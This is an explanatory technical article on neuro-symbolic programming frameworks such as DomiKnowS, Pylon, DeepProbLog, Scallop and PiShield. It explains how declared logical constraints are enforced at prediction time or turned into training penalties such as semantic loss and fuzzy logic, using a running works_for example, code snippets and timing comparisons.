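# Neuro-symbolic programming frameworks and whether their declared constraints hold

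## What are these frameworks, and what do they promise?

A neuro-symbolic programming framework is a software library that connects neural networks to logic. A neural network on its own learns patterns from its training examples. With a framework, the developer can also write down a known rule (every dog is an animal, no traffic light is both red and green), attach it to the network's outputs, and have the software use it during training, prediction or both. The main libraries are DomiKnowS, Pylon, DeepProbLog, Scallop, CCN+, PiShield and DeepLog. Several of them extend PyTorch, a standard library for building neural networks.

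### Labels, decoding and constraints

For each possible label, a classifying network outputs a number between 0 and 1, which developers usually read as a probability. A further step, called decoding, turns these numbers into definite labels. Giunchiglia, Imrie and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning with Requirements*, describe the usual practice, in which the software returns a label if its number exceeds a threshold, often 0.5. Where exactly one of several labels must apply, decoding takes the one with the highest number. Thresholding treats every label separately, so a model can return "red" and "green" for the same light. Giunchiglia and colleagues show a video model doing this one frame after it had labelled the same light as red only.

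A constraint is a logical condition that the labels predicted for an input should satisfy. Here is one for a program that reads sentences and extracts facts about employment:

works_for(x, y) ⇒ person(x) ∧ organisation(y)

*DomiKnowS* (Rajaby Faghihi, Guo and colleagues, 2021) introduces its library with the sentence "Washington is employed by Associated Press" and the constraint works_for(x, y) → person(x) ∧ organisation(y). Here x and y stand for phrases in the sentence, the arrow means "if … then", and ∧ means "and", so if x works for y, x must be a person and y must be an organisation. Suppose a network gives 0.8 to works_for(Washington, Associated Press), 0.9 to person(Washington) and 0.4 to organisation(Associated Press). A threshold of 0.5 accepts the first two labels and rejects the third, which violates the constraint because Washington now works for something that is not an organisation.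 Each number is plausible on its own. Either dropping works_for or accepting organisation would fix the prediction, and the constraint doesn't determine which to change.

Three yes-or-no labels allow eight combinations. The constraint rules out the three in which works_for is true and at least one of the other labels is false. The remaining five are admissible, including all four in which works_for is false, because an implication with a false premise counts as satisfied. A network that never predicts works_for therefore has zero violations, even though it finds no employment relations.

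### From integer programming to libraries

The works_for constraint is older than any of these libraries. It comes from structured prediction, the branch of machine learning in which a system predicts several labels that depend on one another. In 2004 Roth and Yih, in *A Linear Programming Formulation for Global Inference in Natural Language Tasks*, trained one classifier for entities and another for relations on news sentences, without using the constraints in training. At prediction time, they gave each label a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of its probability, so less probable labels had higher penalties. Any combination that broke a constraint received (in theory) an infinite penalty. Finding the joint labelling with the lowest total penalty is an integer linear program, which minimises a linear sum under linear conditions, with variables that can only be 0 or 1. Commercial solvers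 handled it quickly.

For the employment relation, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 46.4 to 52.0. All of the gain came from precision, which rose from 51.6 to 72.9 as the joint step mostly removed false employment claims, while recall fell from 42.1 to 40.4. Roth and Yih also counted incoherent predictions, meaning correctly labelled relations whose arguments had a wrong type. The joint step reduced these from between 5% and 25% to zero. This is expected because each relation in their task fixes the types of both its arguments, and the solver avoids labellings that break this rule.

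Researchers then built frameworks so that programmers would not have to rebuild this machinery for every task. *Learning Based Java for Rapid Development of NLP Systems* (Rizzolo and Roth, 2010) offered a modelling language for programs that learn and then perform inference. In *Better call Saul* (Kordjamshidi, Khashabi and colleagues, 2016), the programmer declares the data as a graph and the constraints in first-order logic. The programmer can then ignore the constraints and train each classifier alone, impose them at prediction time as Roth and Yih had done, or use them in training as well. DomiKnowS, on which Kordjamshidi also worked, applies that design to deep networks. *Pylon* (Ahmed, Li and colleagues, 2022), presented a little later, lets the developer write constraints as PyTorch functions and compiles them into a loss, the quantity that training is meant to lower.

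Other libraries are based on logic programming, in which a program consists of facts and rules, and running it derives answers from them. DeepProbLog builds on ProbLog, a probabilistic relative of the language Prolog, and Scallop builds on Datalog, a language for querying databases. CCN+ and PiShield instead work on the network's output stage. In *DeepLog*, Manhaeve, Colamonaco and colleagues (2026) call the array of mutually incompatible systems an "alphabet soup" and propose a common backend that can emulate many of them.

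In *Mapping the Neuro-Symbolic AI Landscape by Architectures*, Feldstein, Dilkas and colleagues (2024) found that machine learning practitioners had not widely adopted neuro-symbolic AI, and suspected that having to know both logic and neural networks puts people off. Language models may reduce the expertise needed. In *An Agentic Framework for Neuro-Symbolic Programming*, Nafar, Chigurupati and colleagues (2026) built a workflow that turns a plain-language task description into a DomiKnowS program. Its users finished most programs in 10 to 15 minutes, while participants in an earlier study had needed about an hour to write the knowledge part by hand.

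### Techniques and frameworks

*Neuro-Symbolic Frameworks* (Sinha, Premsri and colleagues, 2025) defines a framework as a system that gives developers a language for declaring new problems and lets them configure the neural part, the symbolic part and the interaction between them. It uses "technique" for a solution to a particular task. For example, AlphaGo combined neural networks with a symbolic tree search to play Go, and the Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner answers questions about pictures. The paper also counts training algorithms as techniques, including semantic loss, a penalty computed from the probability that the outputs satisfy a constraint. A framework can host several such algorithms.

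Sinha and colleagues come from the group behind DomiKnowS, and their definition favours a library with many interchangeable algorithms. They also list CCN+ as a framework, although it has essentially one way of using a constraint. The distinction between a framework and a technique is still useful, because any guarantee comes from the technique the developer selects. Knowing that a program was written in DomiKnowS is not enough to tell whether its predictions can violate the declared constraints, because the user can enforce them at prediction time or leave them out of prediction (Rajaby Faghihi et al.).

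### Constraints on answers, or rules that compute them

The same logical sentence can be used in two different ways. *The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine* (Derkinderen, Manhaeve and colleagues, 2025) explains this with an alarm that should sound exactly when there is a burglary or an earthquake. A camera supplies video and a sensor supplies seismic data.

If the developer reads the sentence as a constraint, the model learns to predict burglary, earthquake and alarm. Training adds a penalty whenever the three predictions disagree with the sentence. The alarm remains a separate output after training, so it can still be "no" when the burglary prediction is "yes". If the developer reads the sentence as a rule, or definition, networks predict only burglary and earthquake, and the software computes the alarm from the two. The alarm then agrees with the rule by construction, but it may still be wrong,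 since a false burglary prediction produces a false alarm.

Derkinderen and colleagues describe constraints as a soft bias on the system and rules as a hard one. This fairly describes common usage, but constraints can also be hard. Roth and Yih read their formulas as constraints and enforced them strictly at prediction time. DomiKnowS can do the same, as can any method that changes the output stage to exclude inadmissible predictions.

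Not every sentence suits both readings. The alarm sentence defines exactly when the alarm should sound, so software can compute the alarm from it. The works_for constraint gives only necessary conditions. Knowing that Washington is a person and Associated Press is an organisation does not establish whether Washington works for Associated Press. A network has to predict works_for, and the formula can only check the prediction.

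### The promises

Papers make similar claims for these tools. Derkinderen and colleagues name interpretability, robustness and data-efficiency, as do Nafar and colleagues. Rajaby Faghihi and colleagues expect explicit knowledge to improve explainability, performance and generalisation when data are scarce, and they want to keep that knowledge separate from the learning algorithm. Feldstein and colleagues add guarantees to these benefits, because a plain network may predict outcomes that violate constraints.

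Kong, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Position*, use Sudoku to illustrate the saving in training data. NeurASP, which couples a digit-reading network to a logic solver, satisfied every constraint after 25 training examples, while a purely neural solver needed 216,000 to do comparably well on familiar puzzles. The two systems had different things to learn, because a person had written out the rules of Sudoku for NeurASP and its network only had to read digits. Kong and colleagues acknowledge this difference and reply that it is the point, since writing the rules down makes the learning problem easier. That seems right for Sudoku, where the rules completely determine the solution. But the works_for constraint does very little to determine who employs whom, so it should save much less training data.

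The DomiKnowS paper reports modest results on roughly this task. Using integer programming to impose the constraints at prediction time raised F1 by 1.3 points with all the training data but by only 0.6 points with a quarter of it. A training method that Rajaby Faghihi and colleagues recommend for very low-resource tasks lowered F1 from 0.848 to 0.811 with a quarter of the data. These results don't support the promise, though one benchmark can't refute it.

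The promise of higher accuracy has a better record, but the gains vary by task. On WIQA, a set of questions about cause and effect in described processes, the answers constrain one another. For example, if more evaporation means more rain and more rain means more flooding, then more evaporation means more flooding. Rajaby Faghihi and colleagues raised accuracy on WIQA from 74.22% to 80.35% by combining a training penalty with integer programming. On CIFAR-10, a task of sorting small pictures into ten classes, the gain was only about half a percentage point. This is probably because a constraint can correct a doubtful label only if other, surer labels bear on it, and WIQA's linked questions provide such labels where a single picture with ten mutually exclusive classes mostly does not.

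A buyer who sees the word "constraint" expects consistent outputs, but accurate training alone does not supply them. On ROAD-R, a set of driving videos with declared requirements, Giunchiglia and colleagues report that at least 89% of predictions by ordinarily trained models violated some requirement. They also argue that the software that steers the car will have to respect such requirements anyway, so it is odd to leave them out when building the vision component.

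Because the knowledge is inspectable, a colleague can read the works_for constraint and object to it without examining the network. This benefit is narrower than "explainability" suggests, because the formula does not explain why the network gave Associated Press only 0.4.

Of the promises these frameworks make, DomiKnowS most clearly fulfills the separation of knowledge from algorithm. The developer declares a constraint once and can then try it as a penalty, as a condition on prediction, or as both. Rajaby Faghihi and colleagues call it an open question which method suits which task, so switching easily between them is useful. This flexibility also means that two programs can declare the same constraints and treat them in entirely different ways.

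### What "the constraint holds" can mean

A developer who reports that works_for "holds" in a trained system might mean any of four things.

The weakest promise is that training rewarded satisfying the constraint. The loss included a term that grew when the outputs conflicted with the constraint, and the optimiser reduced it along with the rest of the loss. This term has no effect after training, so the model can still output 0.8, 0.9 and 0.4, which violate the constraint under plain thresholding.

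The developer may instead have run the system on a test set and found few or no violations. This is evidence about sentences like the tested ones. In a Sudoku example from Kong and colleagues, SATNet, a neural solver, solved 98.3% of test puzzles with 31 to 42 digits filled in, as in training, but only 3.2% of those with 17 to 34. The rules were the same for both sets. Since a proper Sudoku has only one solution, a completed grid that is wrong must break a rule or alter a given digit.

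A much stronger claim is that the constraint holds for every possible input. *CASPER* (Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2026) defines a model as compliant with a set of constraints if, for every input in its input space, the labels obtained by taking the highest-scoring value of each variable satisfy all the constraints. In the running example, no sentence, however garbled, may produce works_for together with a "no" for organisation. Standard networks do not guarantee this. Konathala and colleagues say that CCN+ does but Scallop does not, because Scallop gains speed by approximating the logical inference, for instance by keeping only the most probable derivations. Computing answers through rules therefore does not in itself guarantee compliance if the computation is approximate. Kong and colleagues instead favour checking each output as it appears. A checker can certify an individual prediction,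 but somebody must still decide what happens when the check fails.

A model can comply with its constraints on every input and still make false predictions. One that returned the same admissible labels for every sentence would comply. The developer may therefore also want to claim that the symbols mean what their names suggest. Suppose the network has come to apply "organisation" to cities. From "Washington moved to Seattle" it might predict that Washington is a person, that Seattle is an organisation and that Washington works for Seattle, which would satisfy every part of the constraint. Only the training data, not the formula, can tie the word "organisation" to organisations, and they may do it badly. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) makes the general point that a set of constraints may permit several assignments of labels to concepts.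 When a wrong assignment also fits the training answers, researchers call it a reasoning shortcut.

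## What does a developer write down?

A DomiKnowS program has three parts. The developer first describes the problem as a graph of concepts with constraints, then connects data and neural networks to the graph, and then creates a program object for training and testing. The first part doesn't specify a network or algorithm. Rajaby Faghihi and colleagues build all three parts for the news-sentence task that the works_for constraint comes from.

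### The graph and its constraints

Slightly shortened, the graph looks like this:

```python
phrase = Concept(name='phrase')
sentence = Concept(name='sentence')
pair = Concept(name='pair')

sentence.contains(phrase)
pair.has_a(arg1=phrase, arg2=phrase)

entity = phrase(name='entity')
people = entity(name='people')
organization = entity(name='organization')
work_for = pair(name='work_for')
```

Phrases and sentences are units of the input. A pair combines two phrases, and the has_a line names them arg1 and arg2 so that a constraint can refer to either. The last four lines introduce the labels that networks will predict, namely whether each phrase is an entity, a person or an organisation, and whether each pair stands in the work_for relation.

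Because the developer creates `people` from `entity`, DomiKnowS adds an is_a edge between them. This edge is a label relation, since every person is an entity. The library can infer a constraint from it without further code. It can also read constraints from an ontology written in OWL, a standard web language for describing concepts, which saves work for a team that already maintains such an ontology.

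The employment constraint takes one explicit statement:

```python
ifL(work_for('x'),
    andL(people(path=('x', arg1)),
         organization(path=('x', arg2))))
```

Here 'x' stands for any pair, and each path leads from that pair to one of its phrases. The statement has no "for all" sign because DomiKnowS applies it to every pair. A sentence with ten phrases has 90 ordered pairs of different phrases, so one statement produces 90 conditions. A developer can declare the same thing more briefly in the graph with `work_for.has_a(arg1=people, arg2=organization)`.

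Developers combine a handful of such operators:

| Operator | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ifL | if the first holds, so does the second | employment requires a person and an organisation |
| andL | all hold | the two argument types above |
| orL | at least one holds | one of the digit pairs that add up to 3 |
| nandL | not all hold together | no phrase is both a person and an organisation |
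| existsL | some object satisfies the condition | some neighbouring city has a fire station |
| exactL | exactly one holds | an image shows one digit |

In the fire station puzzle, every city must have a station or a neighbour with one. Rajaby Faghihi and colleagues write this rule as an orL whose second part is an existsL over the neighbours. The puzzle requires no learning, so an optimisation solver finds the allocation without a neural network.

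To enforce a constraint at prediction time, DomiKnowS translates it into inequalities over variables that are 0 or 1. Let w, p and o stand for works_for, person and organisation. For the inner andL, the software adds a variable v and three inequalities, which in the usual encoding are v ≤ p, v ≤ o and v ≥ p + o − 1. Together they make v equal 1 exactly when p and o are both 1. The outer ifL then becomes w ≤ v. If Associated Press is not labelled an organisation, o is 0, which forces v and then w to 0. For training, the library can instead translate the same declaration into a measure of how far the model's outputs violate it.

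### Sensors, learners and the choice of algorithm

The second part of the program fills the graph with data and predictions:

```python
phrase['w2v'] = FunctionalSensor('text', forward=word2vec)
phrase[people] = ModuleLearner('w2v', module=Classifier(FEATURE_DIM))
pair[work_for] = ModuleLearner('emb', module=Classifier(FEATURE_DIM*2))
```

A sensor is a computation with no trainable parameters. For example, a ReaderSensor fetches a field from the data, and the FunctionalSensor here turns the text of a phrase into a vector. A learner contains a neural network. The second line attaches a classifier to the concept `people`, which would supply the 0.9 for person(Washington) in the running example. The classifier for work_for has twice as many inputs because it takes two phrases.

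The third part is short:

```python
program = Program(graph, poi=(sentence, phrase, pair),
                  loss=NBCrossEntropyLoss(), metric=PRF1())
program.train(train_reader, test_reader, epochs=10, ...)
```

The `poi` field lists the concepts to train. A developer can create two programs over the same graph to train the phrase classifiers first and then the pair classifiers.

The developer also chooses here how to use the constraints. One option is the primal-dual method, which adds a penalty for violations and adjusts the weight of each constraint during training. Another is the inference-masked loss, which runs the solver during training and holds back corrections to the network where the solver can already recover the true label from the constraints. Sinha and colleagues also list a sampling loss, which estimates from random draws how often the outputs satisfy a constraint. The developer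 can combine any of these with the solver at prediction time.

This flexibility requires a good deal of supporting software around a small classifier. DomiKnowS relies on Gurobi, a commercial solver that is free for academics but free for others only on small problems. Ferrante, Forti and Soldani list external solvers and configuration overhead among DomiKnowS's main limitations in *An Overview of Neuro-Symbolic Frameworks for Software Development*.

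### A Python function or a text file

Pylon requires much less. The developer keeps an existing PyTorch model and writes a function that takes definite labels and returns true or false. Ahmed and colleagues use the rule that only a person can live somewhere. In the same style, the employment constraint would read:

```python
def check_works_for(entity, relation):
    return (all(entity[relation == WORKSFOR_SUBJ] == PER) and
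            all(entity[relation == WORKSFOR_OBJ] == ORG))

works_for_loss = constraint_loss(check_works_for)
```

The developer then adds `works_for_loss` to the training loss. The function tests a finished labelling, but the network outputs probabilities, so Pylon turns the test into a quantity that training can reduce. Pylon first parses the code for logical structure it can use. If it finds none, it can sample labellings and run the function on each, so the function may even query a database or call an outside service.

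Some knowledge is much easier to express this way, such as Ahmed and colleagues' example that most words in a sentence do not refer to people. In Python this is one comparison, `sum(entity != PER) > sum(entity == PER)`. A logical formula would have to list every labelling with few enough people, and that list grows exponentially with sentence length unless the developer introduces auxiliary variables. But a Pylon constraint only affects the loss, and the library has no counterpart to the solver that DomiKnowS can run at prediction time.

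PiShield has the plainest interface of all. Stoian, Tatomir and colleagues (2024), in *PiShield*, describe a network with four outputs for a camera image, in the order traffic light, red, yellow, green. The developer puts the requirements in a text file, one per line:

| Line in the file | Requirement |
|---|---|
| `not y_0 or y_1 or y_2 or y_3` | a traffic light has a colour |
| `not y_0 or not y_1 or not y_2` | it is not both red and yellow |
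| `not y_0 or not y_1 or not y_3` | it is not both red and green |
| `not y_0 or not y_2 or not y_3` | it is not both yellow and green |

The developer calls `build_shield_layer` with the number of outputs and the path to the file, and it returns a layer that corrects the network's outputs. The developer can build this layer into the network before training or apply it afterwards to a model somebody else trained. PiShield also accepts linear inequalities. A hospital generating synthetic patient records can write `y_0 - y_1 >= 0` to keep the maximum haemoglobin value from falling below the minimum.

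Such a file is easy to read but easy to get subtly wrong. Every line in the traffic-light file begins with `not y_0`, so an image labelled red and green but not traffic light satisfies all four lines. The names also refer to positions in the network's output, so if a colleague reorders the outputs, the file remains valid but its meaning changes.

If the outputs for a single pair are works_for, person and organisation, the employment constraint becomes two lines, `not y_0 or y_1` and `not y_0 or y_2`. A whole sentence is harder because the format has no variables that range over phrases. With ten phrases the developer needs 180 lines, two for each ordered pair, and a sentence with eleven phrases needs a different file. Applying the small file to each pair separately avoids this, but then the layer may correct the same phrase to "organisation" in one pair and not in another. The format suits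 tasks with a fixed list of outputs, such as the ROAD-R driving videos, whose 243 requirements fit it directly.

### Adding two digits in three languages

The usual first exercise in this field uses MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. The system takes two images and must output the sum of their digits. The training labels give the sum but not the individual digits, so this is distant supervision.

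In DeepProbLog, two statements describe the task:

```prolog
nn(mnist_net, [X], Y, [0,1,2,3,4,5,6,7,8,9]) :: digit(X, Y).
addition(X, Y, Z) :- digit(X, A), digit(Y, B), Z is A + B.
```

The first statement declares a neural predicate. For an image X, the network `mnist_net` supplies a probability for each of the ten possible values of Y. The second statement is an ordinary Prolog rule, in which `:-` means "if" and a comma means "and". Z is the sum of two images if the first image shows A, the second image shows B, and Z equals A + B. Training computes the probability of the known sum and adjusts the network to raise it.

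The Scallop version is similar:

```
rel sum_2(a + b) = digit_1(a), digit_2(b)
```

The developer passes this rule to Scallop as text from Python, and two PyTorch outputs fill the relations `digit_1` and `digit_2`. DeepProbLog keeps its rules in a separate program file, and the developer must also turn each training example into a query.

DomiKnowS has no rule that computes a sum. As Sinha and colleagues describe their program, it declares concepts for an image, a digit, a pair of images and a sum. It then uses exactL to give each image one digit and each pair one sum. A further set of constraints links the two. For a sum of 3, with the paths left out, the link is:

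```
ifL(sum_is_3,
    orL(andL(first_is_0, second_is_3),
        andL(first_is_1, second_is_2),
        andL(first_is_2, second_is_1),
        andL(first_is_3, second_is_0)))
```

There are 19 possible sums, from 0 to 18, and together their constraints list all 100 combinations of two digits. A Python loop can generate these constraints. For two numbers of two digits each, the same approach would list 10,000 combinations. In the rule languages, the developer writes the arithmetic once, but the software still has to search through combinations when it runs, so these languages don't avoid the growth entirely.

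The employment constraint fits the rule languages less well. A developer could define a new relation:

```prolog
employed(X, Y) :- works_for(X, Y), person(X), organisation(Y).
```

If networks supply probabilities of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.4 for the three conditions and the program treats them as independent, `employed` has a probability of 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.288, and a threshold of 0.5 rejects it. The `works_for` output is still 0.8, so an application that reads it directly instead of reading `employed` bypasses the rule's check on argument types.

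### What each language makes awkward

Suppose the developer of the digit task obtains labels for some individual digits. In DomiKnowS, every concept can have its own labels and its own loss, so these labels can train the digit classifier directly while the sum still trains the whole system. DeepProbLog normally has one loss, on the answer to the query. Sinha and colleagues consider supervision at several levels a general need that most frameworks serve poorly. Their point is fairly persuasive where a model might learn the wrong meanings for intermediate symbols, because a few digit labels are direct evidence of what the symbol "3" should refer to.

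DeepProbLog does not support simultaneous queries about the same input, so in one of their test programs Sinha and colleagues had to merge two conditions into a single query and could not train on a separate answer for each. DomiKnowS accepts simultaneous queries, but the developer must put every possible query into the graph in advance and switch each one on or off for a given example. In another task, with two choices for each of three conditions, the DeepProbLog program needed eight named queries, while Scallop needed one general formula and hand-written Python to connect it to the right network outputs.

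How easy it is to write "some" or "every" also depends on the framework. To check whether a picture contains a red shape above a blue circle, a Scallop developer writes `ans() :- red(i), blue(j), circle(j), above(i, j)`. The rule succeeds if any choice of i and j works, so "some" needs no explicit quantifier. DomiKnowS uses `existsL` for "some", but its constraints apply to all objects of a kind, so "every" needs no quantifier. A logic program usually expresses "every" as the absence of a counterexample. In Pylon, both are ordinary Python tests over a list of labels.

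Recursion is where the rule languages have the clearest advantage. Li, in *Neurosymbolic Programming in Scallop*, lists it with negation and aggregation among the language's features. Suppose a network reads from documents who manages whom, and the developer wants to know who outranks whom:

```
rel outranks(x, y) = manages(x, y)
rel outranks(x, z) = outranks(x, y), manages(y, z)
```

These rules follow a chain of managers of any length and derive only the pairs that some chain supports. A developer can turn both lines into if-then constraints, but the constraints are weaker. They require certain pairs to be present and never exclude the rest, so a prediction in which everybody outranks everybody would satisfy them. Ferrante and colleagues caution that recursive Scallop programs may fail to terminate.

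Of the 19 general-purpose frameworks they found in their review, only nine had enough documentation for an outside developer to install them and run an example, including Pylon, DomiKnowS, DeepProbLog and Scallop. Pylon's code was last changed in December 2021, DeepProbLog's in August 2024, Scallop's in May 2025 and DomiKnowS's in December 2025. A developer starting a new project has to weigh Pylon's elegant interface against four years without maintenance.

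### A timed comparison

Sinha and colleagues wrote the same four tasks in DomiKnowS, DeepProbLog and Scallop and measured time and memory, averaging over five runs. They published the figures in 2025 and kept them in the 2026 journal version.

The first task is to add two digits. "Toy NER", named after the task of recognising names in text, uses random vectors for three persons and three locations. Networks are trained on the answers to compound questions, from which they have to learn who is a real person and who works where. In the mathematical task, they answer questions about two lists of six numbers, covering properties of each list and a relation between them. In the visual task, they determine whether a red shape appears above a blue circle, using 1,000 synthetic images for training and 1,000 for testing. Each cell gives the time per training sample and per test sample in milliseconds,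 and memory use in megabytes.

| Task | DomiKnowS | DeepProbLog | Scallop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit sum | 37.72 / 2.34 / 574 | 5.84 / 3.24 / 740 | 6.50 / 2.35 / 581 |
| Toy NER | 14.86 / 14.29 / 577 | 20.74 / 20.47 / 3,767 | 1.50 / 1.05 / 297 |
| Mathematical | 77.46 / 69.58 / 1,039 | 5.54 / 5.07 / 1,588 | 0.95 / 0.22 / 345 |
| Visual question | 81.02 / 60.52 / 1,413 | 755.13 / 363.81 / 1,346 | 13.17 / 22.66 / 768 |

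Scallop is fastest or nearly so throughout. DeepProbLog trains fastest on the digit sum but takes 57 times as long as Scallop on the visual question. The images there are simple, with only three to five objects in a positive example, but DeepProbLog's exact engine must account for each object's colour and shape and for the relation between each ordered pair. This is probably why its training time rises so steeply. Sinha and colleagues, whose own group developed DomiKnowS, attribute its slow training to the overhead of loading the whole data graph into memory.

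LEFT is a narrower system that uses a language model to translate questions about pictures into logic. On the visual question, it needed 6.19 ms per training sample, less than half the time taken by Scallop, which is a general language.

Measurements this small can show a steep rise such as DeepProbLog's and give a developer a rough idea of fixed overhead, but they are poor evidence of finer differences. For example, Scallop took longer to test a visual example than to train on one, although testing involves no learning, so something other than reasoning must account for part of the time. The comparison also doesn't measure accuracy or violation rates, so a program that runs fast may still produce wrong answers.

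In all four tasks, training uses the answer to a final question, which is the situation DeepProbLog and Scallop address most directly. None resembles the employment task, where each label has its own training data and the constraint only has to keep the labels consistent. The results are therefore weak evidence of how much overhead DomiKnowS adds in its natural use, or how its solver would perform with hundreds of constraints.

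The Toy NER timings are also not strictly comparable, because the DeepProbLog and Scallop programs, as described, seem to check different conditions. The task has two conditions. The first requires persons 1 and 2 to be real and to work in their locations, and the second requires this of person 2 or person 3. According to the paper, the DeepProbLog program checks whether both hold. Since the first implies the second, the result never depends on person 3. The formula given for Scallop is `P1*P2*W1*W2 + P3*W3`. If `*` means "and" and `+` means "or", this is also true when only person 3 is real and at work.

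### One language or one backend

van Krieken, Badreddine and colleagues (2024), in *ULLER*, had warned of this sort of trouble. Anyone who compares frameworks must write the same knowledge in several languages, which they call time-consuming and error-prone even for experts. They propose a single language, based on first-order logic, that every system could read. The digit task, with the extra condition that the two digits differ, becomes:

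∀x ∈ T ( n₁ := f(x.im1), n₂ := f(x.im2) ( n₁ + n₂ = x.sum ∧ n₁ ≠ n₂ ) )

T is the set of training examples, and f is the neural network, which is written like any other function. The sign := binds a name to the result of a function, and the brackets show where that name applies. The brackets matter when the result is uncertain. If a program throws a die once and checks whether the result is both a six and even, the probability that both conditions hold is 1/6. If it throws the die separately for each condition, the probability is 1/6 × 1/2 = 1/12. Ordinary logical notation doesn't show which of these the author meant, and van Krieken and colleagues point out that many probabilistic frameworks silently assume a single throw.

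ULLER standardizes how a developer writes a formula but leaves its numerical meaning to the chosen system. With the running example's outputs of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.4, the employment constraint is false under the classical reading, which first takes the most likely value of each label. Under the probabilistic reading, the constraint has a probability of 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.488. A fuzzy reading treats the outputs as degrees of truth and gives 0.4 if it uses the minimum for "and" and the maximum for "or". A shared language would remove the translation errors, but two systems could still train on different numbers for the same formula.

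In 2026, Manhaeve, who co-wrote the ULLER paper, and colleagues reported that ULLER had no public implementation, so its practical usefulness was unclear. They also doubt that one syntax can suit research communities with different habits, so DeepLog leaves the languages unchanged and provides a shared layer beneath them, which turns formulas from different front ends into circuits that run on graphics processors. A developer who wants only a constraint can load it from a file in DIMACS, the standard text format for logic solvers, and add the resulting module to a PyTorch loss in two lines. The developer of a new framework can switch from a probabilistic to a fuzzy interpretation by replacing a component and keep the rest of the program.

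## How does a constraint become a training penalty?

Networks learn by gradient descent, in which the software computes how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, then moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. A count of constraint violations can't guide this process because it doesn't respond to small changes. If organisation(Associated Press) rises from 0.40 to 0.41, for example, a threshold of 0.5 still rejects it and the count stays the same. Most methods therefore replace the true-or-false result with a number that does respond, computed from 0.8, 0.9 and 0.4.

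### Semantic loss

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, read the network's outputs as probabilities of independent events. Imagine drawing each label at random, so that works_for comes out true 80% of the time, person 90% and organisation 40%. Semantic loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that such a draw satisfies the constraint. For a constraint α and outputs p₁, …, pₙ:

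L(α, p) = −log Σ [ Π pᵢ · Π (1 − pᵢ) ]

The sum covers every combination of labels that satisfies α. The first product covers the labels that are true in that combination, and the second covers those that are false. The employment example gives:

| works_for | person | organisation | Probability | Admissible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | either | either | 0.200 | yes |
| yes | yes | yes | 0.288 | yes |
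| yes | yes | no | 0.432 | no |
| yes | no | yes | 0.032 | no |
| yes | no | no | 0.048 | no |

The probabilities of the admissible rows add up to 0.488, which equals 1 − 0.8 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.4). The loss is −ln 0.488 = 0.717. Thresholding returns the most probable combination, which has probability 0.432 and violates the constraint.

The satisfaction probability is S = 1 − w + w·p·o, where w, p and o are the network's outputs for works_for, person and organisation. The derivatives of S show how fast it changes with each output. The network produces each output by computing an unbounded score for the label in its last layer, then converting that score to a value between 0 and 1 with a sigmoid function. The push that semantic loss exerts on a score equals the label's probability among admissible draws minus its present probability.

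| Label | Present output | Derivative of S | Probability among admissible draws | Push on the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| works_for | 0.8 | −0.64 | 0.59 | −0.21 |
| person | 0.9 | +0.32 | 0.96 | +0.06 |
| organisation | 0.4 | +0.72 | 0.75 | +0.35 |

Training therefore lowers works_for and raises the other two, organisation the most. If gradient descent acted on these three scores alone, two steps of size 1 would bring the outputs to about 0.73, 0.91 and 0.56, and thresholding them would give an admissible prediction.

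That is the right correction for "Washington is employed by Associated Press", but only because of the starting numbers. If the network had given organisation only 0.1, the pushes would have been −0.54 on works_for and +0.24 on organisation, and training would mainly have weakened a true employment claim. The penalty doesn't indicate which label is wrong, so the correction falls largely on whichever label the network can change most easily.

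Xu and colleagues derive the formula from a list of axioms. For example, a constraint must never have a lower loss than a weaker one that follows from it, and requiring a single label must give the same loss as an ordinary training label, −log p. They prove that only this formula and its multiples satisfy all the axioms. Logically equivalent ways of writing a constraint therefore always have the same loss.

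The developer multiplies the penalty by a hand-chosen weight and adds it to the model's existing loss. The penalty needs no labels, so it can also train the network on unlabelled data. With 100 labelled MNIST digits and the constraint that each image belongs to exactly one class, Xu and colleagues raised accuracy from 78.5% to 98.4%. When every image was labelled, the penalty made no real difference, because the network already fitted labels that satisfied the constraint. Much of the gain seems to come from pushing the network towards confident predictions on unlabelled images, since a simpler penalty that rewards confident predictions, with no logic in it, reached 96.3%.

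### Fuzzy logic

Fuzzy logic, which treats 0.8 as a degree of truth, computes the truth of a formula by replacing "and", "or" and "if" with arithmetic. There are many ways to do this, and the three best known give the running example three different values:

| | Product | Łukasiewicz | Gödel |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | a·b | max(a + b − 1, 0) | min(a, b) |
| a or b | a + b − a·b | min(a + b, 1) | max(a, b) |
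| if a then c | 1 − a + a·c | min(1 − a + c, 1) | max(1 − a, c) |
| person and organisation | 0.36 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| the whole constraint | 0.488 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| derivative for works_for | −0.64 | −1 | 0 |
| derivative for person | +0.32 | +1 | 0 |
| derivative for organisation | +0.72 | +1 | +1 |

The values are close together, but the derivatives differ more. Under Łukasiewicz logic, the derivative is as large for person as for organisation, although person is already at 0.9. Gödel logic changes only organisation.

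Product logic matches semantic loss here only because each label occurs once in the formula. A developer could also write the constraint as two conditions, "if works_for then person" and "if works_for then organisation", as PiShield's file format requires. Product logic then gives 0.92 × 0.52 = 0.478, because it multiplies the two conditions as if they were independent, although both involve works_for. The Łukasiewicz value rises from 0.5 to 0.6, while semantic loss still uses 0.488. The way a constraint is written can therefore make a fuzzy penalty useless. When Xu and colleagues tried a fuzzy version of their exactly-one constraint, one encoding always had the value 1 and another stayed within 0.01 of 1, so the network learned nothing from either.

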